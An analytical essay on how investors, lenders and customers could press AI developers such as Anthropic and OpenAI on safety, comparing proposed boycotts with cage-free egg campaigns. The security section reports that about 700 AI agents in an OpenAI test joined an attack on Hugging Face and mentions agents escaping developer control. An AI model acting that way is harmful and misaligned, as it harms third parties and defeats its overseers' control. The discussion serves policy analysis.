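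American rules have become less favourable to shareholder proposals. In 2020 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, raised the shareholding required to file one. An investor with $2,000 of shares must have owned them for three years, and only someone with at least $25,000 can file after one year. Under those thresholds, a person who bought $2,000 of Anthropic stock in the IPO would have to wait until November 2029 to file.

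Companies can also leave some proposals off the ballot, and they used to ask the SEC's staff first whether it would object. In February 2025 the staff made it easier to exclude proposals on social issues that were not significant to the company. That November it said it would stop giving its view on most requests until October 2026. A company could go ahead if it declared that it had a reasonable basis for excluding the proposal. The investor who filed the proposal could still sue, but a lawsuit costs far more than writing a proposal.

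At Anthropic, the founders' majority extends to shareholder proposals generally, so investors can use a proposal to get publicity but cannot expect to win. Such companies are becoming common. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter that Lichtenberg cites.

### Lenders and the conditions they set

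AI companies also borrow, and a refusal to lend can do more harm than a sale of shares, as it did with coal and apartheid South Africa. Chase Manhattan's refusal to lend set off a run on South Africa, which had $14 billion of short-term debt and few reserves. Alphabet and Microsoft, by contrast, earn enough to repay their lenders even if their AI projects disappoint. They also sell bonds to thousands of insurers, pension funds and other investors, who are harder to organise than the few dozen banks that financed coal.

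Anthropic's position is somewhat different because some of its most important lenders are also its suppliers. Broadcom, which makes chips, offers it $42 billion in notes to help pay for computing equipment (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The 9 percent interest is added to the debt rather than paid in cash. A company willing to borrow at 9 percent is unlikely to abandon a data centre because the rate has risen to 9.5. Broadcom also has little reason to withhold the money, since the loans help pay for equipment it supplies. In November, Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock, according to Zinner.

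Lenders can influence a borrower more directly by attaching conditions to the money. Anthropic's funders already do this, but for commercial reasons:

- Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on whether Anthropic meets revenue targets.
- AMD agreed to invest up to $5 billion as Anthropic received and installed its chips.
- Amazon's credit line opens as Amazon delivers computing capacity, according to Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

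These terms reward fast growth. A developer that held back a flagship model for safety reasons might miss a revenue target, and so lose funding as well as sales. Zinner adds that the fact that suppliers have these rights does not prove that any of them has used the rights to pressure Anthropic.

Lenders could also use these contracts to reward caution. Banks already make loans whose interest rate rises slightly if the borrower misses an environmental target. A lender could charge a developer a higher rate if an outside assessor found that it had skipped the tests in its own published safety policy. On a $42 billion loan, an extra 0.25 percentage points would cost $105 million a year. The imaginary developer in the first section would spend $5 million to publish its safety tests to avoid that charge, but it would not accept a delay that cost $500 million in profit.

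A higher interest rate would let the lender earn more when the developer misbehaves, so it would be better to stop further borrowing until the developer has run the tests. The lender and developer would also have to agree on who judges the results, and the developer would want a definition precise enough to stop the lender from using safety as an excuse to withdraw.

A lender has more reason to be cautious than a shareholder, because it earns only interest if the developer succeeds but can lose the whole loan if lawsuits ruin the company. But its financial concern is limited to what it is owed. In a disaster that cost the world $1 trillion, a lender of $42 billion would lose at most that amount plus interest. Requiring the developer to buy insurance might not cover the remaining losses, because Anthropic warns that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

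Campaigners may find it easier to influence the banks that arrange share and bond sales than the investors who buy the shares and bonds. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's IPO, and few banks could manage a sale of that size. One of these banks could add an outside review of a developer's safety practices to the checks it already carries out before a sale. But it would risk losing the fee to a rival, and an agreement among the banks to require a review could break antitrust law.

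### What a seller gives up

The standard objection to divestment is that it transfers votes from investors who care about safety to investors who don't. Suppose 36 percent of a company's votes support a proposal on AI, and the holders of a third of those votes sell their shares to people who vote with management. Support falls to 24 percent, and the managers have less reason to respond. At Microsoft or Amazon, where each share carries one vote, this is a good reason to keep the shares.

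The objection that divestment gives up a shareholder's vote is much weaker at Anthropic, Meta and Alphabet, because the founders win the votes whoever owns the other shares. At Anthropic, a public shareholder's vote could affect the result if the founders were divided or most of them had left. Otherwise, a seller loses little more than the chance to protest by voting, and a well-publicised sale might be a more effective protest.

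Supporters of divestment reply that selling shares can stigmatize a company in a way that a losing shareholder vote does not. The closest example in AI involves Palantir, an American company that sells data and AI software to armies and police forces. In October 2024 Storebrand, a Norwegian asset manager, announced that it had sold about $24 million of Palantir shares because it feared that Palantir's work for Israel could implicate Storebrand in breaches of humanitarian law. The sale made international news, but Palantir's shares rose roughly fourfold over the next year.

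A company can suffer stigma even while its share price rises, and the effects might first appear in recruitment or lost contracts. But stigma depends on other people sharing the seller's judgement, and the investors who bought $119.5 billion of Anthropic's stock had read its warning that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A university that sold its shares with a general statement about the dangers of AI would tell these investors nothing new. It would do better to name a specific test that the developer had promised but skipped. It could also keep $25,000 of the shares, enough to file a proposal on the same subject the following year.

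## Proposed boycotts over AI safety, and the cage-free egg campaigns

QuitGPT began over political donations, and the people campaigning to keep GPT-4o wanted OpenAI to be less cautious. A few writers have instead proposed boycotts to press developers to be more careful. Supporters of this kind of pressure often cite animal welfare groups, which won nearly 2,600 promises from food companies to stop using eggs from caged hens.

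### Proposals aimed at safety

In 2024 several leading safety researchers left OpenAI, and journalists revealed that the company had made departing employees sign unusually strict agreements not to criticise it. *Cancelling GPT subscription*, a post on a forum for effective altruists, urged as many people as possible to stop paying for ChatGPT. Two proposals on LessWrong, a forum whose users have long been interested in AI risk, set clearer conditions: Peter McCluskey's *Boycott OpenAI* (2024) and *OpenAI Boycott Revisit*.

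In *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of large language models, called on the public to boycott the whole industry. PauseAI, a protest group, has an equally ambitious goal but has mostly pursued it through demonstrations and lobbying.

| Proposal | Target | Demand | When it would end | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCluskey | OpenAI, mainly its recruitment | Clear reform, such as firing Sam Altman | When OpenAI reforms | Altman was still chief executive in 2026 |
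| *OpenAI Boycott Revisit* | OpenAI subscriptions | Protection for staff who warn of dangers, plus other goals | Each signer chooses a condition | It does not seem to have become a large campaign |
| Marcus | All frontier developers | A pause on AI that people cannot trust | When developers "get their house in order" | New models from three developers within about ten weeks |
| PauseAI | Governments and developers | A treaty halting the training of the most powerful models | When developers can build them safely | No treaty by late 2026 |

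McCluskey wanted to discourage good researchers from working at OpenAI, and did not expect cancelled subscriptions to hurt the company. He thought a few refusals could decide whether OpenAI led the field in five years or came a distant third. He also warned recruits that the value of its unusual form of equity depended on how far they could trust the company to treat holders fairly. The Pentagon contract later gave some support to his focus on researchers, since OpenAI's researchers probably influenced the new terms more than its subscribers did.

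*OpenAI Boycott Revisit* proposed a "modular" petition, in which each signer picks the change that would bring them back. The core demands came from the Right to Warn letter of June 2024, in which current and former employees of AI companies asked for the freedom to raise concerns about risk without retaliation. If 100,000 subscribers signed, 60,000 asking for whistleblower protections and 40,000 for the computing power that OpenAI had promised its safety researchers, OpenAI could win back $14.4 million a year in subscriptions by protecting whistleblowers. It would then have less reason to meet the more expensive demand for computing power, because only 40,000 people would still be boycotting.

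OpenAI had already backed away from its non-disparagement agreements in May 2024, after press reports and complaints from staff. So before either LessWrong proposal appeared, journalists had won one of the concessions that were easiest for OpenAI to make.

Marcus's demand would cost developers far more. He wants them to stop building, or at least deploying, "incorrigible AI", by which he means any AI that people cannot trust. Safety researchers usually use the word for systems that resist correction. Marcus thinks large language models are inherently unreliable, so his demand would cover nearly every current chatbot and agent. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and says the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Marcus doubts that AI will wipe out humanity, but he fears engineered diseases,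 wars and attacks on infrastructure.

To comply, OpenAI or Anthropic would have to withdraw the products that bring in almost all its revenue. By the inequality L + R > C, a boycott could force that only by threatening a loss of similar size. Marcus also doesn't say how to judge whether a developer has fixed its problems, so a company that improved could not tell whether its customers would return. He published the essay on 9 September, and by 19 November OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released new models (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI #195*).

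PauseAI has sometimes asked for much less than a treaty. In June 2025 it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office because Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a full safety report on it. Google had promised greater openness at a government summit in Seoul the year before, so the protesters could compare its conduct with that promise. The cage-free egg campaigns also depended on dated public commitments.

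### How the egg campaigns worked

American animal welfare groups first tried to change the law. California voters approved a measure on hen housing in 2008, but a federal bill that the Humane Society of the United States and the egg industry supported together never passed. Campaigners then put more effort into persuading food companies, usually in four steps:

1. They chose one company with a well-known brand and asked it privately to stop buying eggs from caged hens.
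2. If it refused, they escalated, with petitions, protests and publicity that connected the brand with the cages.
3. They ended the campaign when the company publicly promised to use only cage-free eggs by a certain year.
4. They checked its progress and named it publicly if it fell behind.

Some groups specialised in cooperating with companies, while others threatened them. According to The Humane League's *Cage-Free Eggsposé* (2026), most companies gave themselves about ten years to go cage-free. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of 95 groups in 75 countries, ranks companies each year in five sectors, including hotels and supermarkets.

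The cage-free egg campaigns threatened companies' brands and did not need many shoppers to stop buying. But a company that pledged to refuse eggs from caged hens became a boycotter itself. Campaigners had created a boycott of cage farming by pressing the farmers' business customers.

Farmers responded because they must decide years in advance what kind of barn to build. A large buyer's promise to go cage-free by a set date is better evidence of future demand than surveys of shoppers, who may say they care about hens and then buy the cheapest carton. The promise also makes a new caged barn a risky investment, because the barn could lose customers long before it wears out. The Humane League reports that American producers stopped announcing new or expanded caged farms in 2021. Nancy Barr, who heads a Michigan poultry association, said that farmers there had spent more than a decade converting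 barns and that egg costs had stayed low.

A pledge is weaker evidence of demand if the buyer can quietly drop it. Poultry Times' *Cage-free egg pledges yielding to market reality* cites research by CoBank, a farm lender, which found that 229 companies made cage-free pledges just as egg prices were collapsing. Cheap conventional eggs gave those companies a reason to delay. Monitoring helps counter the temptation to delay, though some companies have since removed their pledges or stopped reporting.

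### What happened to the hens

The share of American hens living outside cages has risen more than thirteenfold since 2008. The figures up to 2016 come from the US Department of Agriculture, and the later ones come from WATTAgNet's *US cage-free egg pledges coming due, chaos not expected*, Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled* and the Iowa Egg Council's *Egg Industry Statistics*.

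| Date | Cage-free share of US laying hens |
|---|---|
| 2008 | 3.5% |
| 2012 | 6.0% |
| 2014 | 5.7% |
| 2016 | 9.9% |
| November 2023 | 38.8% |
| 2025 | 45.7% |
| May 2026 | about 48% |

On 1 July 2026 the United States had 148.8 million cage-free hens, 126.9 million of them non-organic (USDA, 2026), still well short of the number needed to meet companies' pledges. WATTAgNet's *Two-thirds of US flock must be cage free to meet demand*, from about 2016, reported a USDA estimate that the pledges would require 213.8 million cage-free hens by 2026. Farmers then had 16.6 million non-organic cage-free hens and have since added about 110 million, or 56 percent of the increase that the pledges implied.

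Campaigners at the Open Wing Alliance reported a more favorable figure in 2025, finding that companies had fulfilled 92 percent of the pledges due by 2024, up from 89 percent a year earlier. That figure covers 1,147 companies worldwide and gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a giant supermarket. If the 8 percent that failed each bought ten times as many eggs as each of the others, companies would have switched only 53 percent of the promised eggs to cage-free.

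Large buyers seem to be slowing the shift to cage-free eggs. *Why US Supermarkets Are Delaying the Cage-Free Egg Revolution*, 112.ua's summary of a Vox article, attributes much of the delay to grocery chains, which control more than half of the American egg market. Food manufacturers have also fallen behind. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) says that Land O'Lakes, a dairy company, and Flowers Foods, a baker, have fallen short of pledges they made a decade ago.

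Polanco (2026) warns in *Tactics In Practice* that data on pledges cannot prove that the campaigns caused the shift to cage-free eggs, because American states and the European Union also passed laws on hen housing. Caputo, Lusk and Tonsor (2023), whose research the egg and grocery industries helped fund, credit state laws, retailers' pledges and consumer demand together. Ten states, home to about a quarter of Americans, have passed cage-free laws. If all those laws were in force and covered every egg sold in those states, they could account for roughly half of today's cage-free share.

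The pledges probably contributed a good part of the rest. The cage-free share was flat from 2012 to 2014, then began to climb as large companies made their pledges in 2015 and 2016. The laws and pledges also reinforced each other. A company that has already paid to switch loses less from a law than competitors that haven't, and may welcome one that makes them pay too.

### Where AI differs from eggs

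Campaigners could press AI developers directly, as the egg campaigns pressed food companies. A closer copy of those campaigns would treat the developer as the farmer and press its customers, such as banks, hospitals and retailers. Each customer would promise to buy AI only from developers that met a certain standard by a certain date. The customers would need to make these promises separately, because a joint refusal to buy can break antitrust law.

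The standard for cage-free eggs was easy to write. The egg industry's definition, reported in Poultry Times' *UEP sets cage-free eggs definition*, requires that hens can roam indoors and have litter, perches, nests and places to scratch. An inspector can check this by walking through a barn. United Egg Producers' *The Unscrambled Egg Brochure* (2024) puts the cost of certifying a million hens at about $5,500 for members, or about $18 per million eggs if each hen lays 300 a year. The trade group also says that every state's cage-free law follows its standards.

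An inspector can see whether hens are caged, but nobody can certify an AI model as safe in this way, because a model may behave well in every test and badly in a situation the testers did not think of. A standard could instead specify what a developer must do, such as letting outsiders test each model for two weeks. Compliance would be easy to check but would not guarantee a safe model.

Animal welfare groups have asked companies to commit to a standard before it was finished. They wanted companies to use slower-growing chickens but did not yet know which breeds were best, so they asked for a promise to use whatever breeds a named certifier later approved. A bank could likewise promise to require tests chosen by an independent body, which could change them as models improved.

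For AI safety boycotts, the cost of meeting a demand is a bigger obstacle than defining the demand. If a cage-free egg costs a restaurant five cents more, a one-egg breakfast sandwich that sells for $5 costs an extra 1 percent of its price to make, and the restaurant can calculate this in advance. A frontier developer that falls behind its rivals could lose customers, researchers and investors for years, so it cannot set an upper limit on its losses from meeting a demand. But the same rivalry also makes refusing a campaign riskier, because losing a few key researchers hurts most in a close race. Pressure can therefore still work when the demand does not slow the developer down.

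A partial victory also does more for hens than for AI safety. Each converted barn helps the hens inside it, whatever other farmers do, but if one of five AI developers stops training dangerous models and the other four continue, the public may be hardly any safer. Food companies took ten years to carry out their pledges, while the three developers Marcus targeted released new models within ten weeks.

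### Four possible demands

These differences matter much more for some safety demands than for others:

| Demand | Cost to the developer | Can outsiders check it? | Effect if one developer complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish risk reports | Low | Yes, except for what the report omits | Moderate: gives outsiders evidence and a standard for rivals |
| Outside testing before release | Low to high, depending on the delay | Yes, if the testers can publish | Moderate: can catch faults in that developer's models |
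| Stronger security | Medium to high | Partly, through confidential audits | Protects its own models, but not its rivals' |
| Pause | Very high | Releases yes, secret training hardly | Small if rivals continue |

**Risk reports.** The developer in the first section's imaginary example would accept a demand for risk reports, because publishing its tests costs so little. Anyone can see whether a report appeared on time, but outsiders would find it harder to tell whether the developer had left out an alarming result. Campaigners should therefore also ask for an independent reviewer with access to the unpublished evidence. A candid report may attract more criticism than a vague one, and if campaigners punished a developer for candour, other developers would learn to disclose less.

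**Outside testing.** The testers' fees are small compared with what a developer loses by waiting for the tests. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, points out that developers recover much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up (quoted in Willison 2026). In the imaginary example, a three-month delay would cost $500 million, or about $38 million a week. The developer would therefore accept almost two weeks of delay to avoid the $75 million cost of refusing, or somewhat less after paying the testers. It could shorten the delay by giving the testers access during training. OpenAI has taken a step towards this with what Mowshowitz calls "somewhat embedded evaluators". The US government issued an order in June 2026 on access to models before release, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*.

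A developer already has a commercial reason to secure its model weights, since a thief could give them to a competitor. Campaigners would need to ask for more protection than the developer would buy for itself, and they could not easily check the result, because publishing the details would help attackers. Security also has to stop AI agents from escaping a developer's control. The campaign website *Do not accept* cites a Reuters report that about 700 agents in an OpenAI test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation group METR investigated the agents' behaviour, so outsiders can at least examine a security failure after it happens. If three developers have equally capable models and only one has good security, a thief can still steal from the other two.

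A developer that paused alone would bear all the losses while its rivals took its customers. Anthropic once promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. *Do not accept* reports that Anthropic dropped this promise in 2026 on the grounds that a pause made no sense if rivals kept racing ahead. Customers could see whether a developer had stopped releasing models, but not whether it was still training them in private.

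Campaigners could instead ask each developer to promise to pause if its main rivals did so too, under outside inspection. A developer would give up nothing until the others agreed. The heads of major AI companies called for a pause in September 2026, according to Fight for the Future's *Don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026), so refusing to sign would be awkward. Governments would probably have to arrange the pause itself, to inspect data centres and to protect the companies from antitrust suits.

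Customers would do best to start with a pledge on reports and outside testing, the requirements most like a cage-free rule. For example, a hospital group could pledge that from July 2027 it will buy only from developers that give an approved tester two weeks with each new frontier model and let the tester publish its findings.

### All developers, one developer or the law

Marcus would boycott every frontier developer because he thinks they are all knowingly taking a risk that the public never agreed to. On this view, customers who choose the most careful company are still funding the dangerous activity. In 2026, about 150 French public figures, including the novelist Annie Ernaux, also called for a boycott of generative AI, but over copyright, the environment and creative jobs.

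McCluskey was comfortable paying Anthropic, which he considered "a good deal more ethical than OpenAI", though he admitted his evidence was weak. Rutger Bregman also prefers a single target, but for tactical reasons. *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT* reproduces a post in which he compares the ChatGPT boycott to the one in Montgomery, Alabama, where Black residents stopped using one city's buses in 1955 rather than trying to boycott all of segregated America.

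The two sides disagree mainly about how much developers differ. If the most careful developer is much less likely to cause a disaster, moving money towards it makes the world safer and gives the others a reason to become more careful. If all of them are building something that none can control, their differences matter little. Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause is evidence for Marcus's side, at least on pausing, the most expensive demand. A buycott can guard against broken promises by rewarding a practice that customers can check, and ending if the practice stops.

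Others would put the effort into legislation. Evan Greer, director of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, says "we can't trust the AI industry to regulate itself" and demands strict rules and accountability for harm. A reader who replied to McCluskey thought the public should not have to guess which developer is most responsible, and recommended writing to politicians in support of SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of large models. Clubic's *Boycotter l'IA, est-ce vraiment la meilleure façon de la combattre ?* (2026) also favours law and regulation, because AI is now part of so many products and individuals are only part of the market.

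Marcus would also welcome regulation. He was hopeful when he testified to the US Senate in 2023, but he says legislators have since put nothing substantial to a vote, and he calls a boycott a last resort. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024. Marcus and those who prefer legislation therefore disagree largely about whether politicians will act in time. Cecile (2026) is more pessimistic about both methods, arguing in *AI sucks. Hating it is not enough* that people cannot boycott AI out of existence and can "barely *regulate* it in any way that matters".

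Bregman's own example, the Montgomery bus boycott, suggests that campaigners can use both boycotts and the law. The boycott lasted more than a year and ended when the Supreme Court's ruling against segregated buses took effect. It kept attention on segregation until the court made desegregation binding, much as cage-free laws now bind companies that never pledged to go cage-free.

### China and lost influence

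Marcus expected critics to ask about China. He quotes the commentator Alyssa Farah Griffin, who wrote that American self-regulation is meaningless while China continues to advance. He answers that "it is time to make a deal with China". He also cites the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that if developers build something dangerous because they think China will build it anyway, they should be extremely sure that China will.

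Thompson's point is a good reason to investigate what China intends, but it does not show that China would stop. Marcus's answer also depends on governments, since boycotters cannot negotiate a treaty. If American developers had already stopped under pressure from customers, Chinese negotiators would have less reason to offer anything in return. A deal would also need inspections. *Nathan Goes to China #3* names a device by Amodo Design as the closest existing technology for checking how a data centre uses its computers. American and Chinese officials held talks on AI around President Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026.

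The objection is a serious argument against a pause but a weak one against the other three demands. A Chinese developer gains little when an American one publishes a risk report or spends two weeks on outside tests, and better security makes American models harder for anyone to steal.

Another objection is that a boycott removes the customers who care most about safety. Suppose a developer hears from 50 customers who want stronger safeguards and 200 who want fewer refusals. If 40 of the 50 leave, requests for fewer refusals outnumber requests for safeguards by twenty to one instead of four to one. Boycotters also lose a useful tool, which one of McCluskey's readers thought harmed them more than the company. The reader also claimed, without giving an argument, that donating less than $1 a month to safety groups would offset a ChatGPT subscription.

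A boycott with a stated condition avoids part of this problem, because the company knows what would bring customers back. Another reader suggested a coordinated one-month boycott, which would send most of the same message with less burden on participants. An individual subscriber has little influence to lose by leaving. A company that spends millions of dollars a year on AI has much more influence, and it can keep using the model while making its next contract conditional on outside tests.
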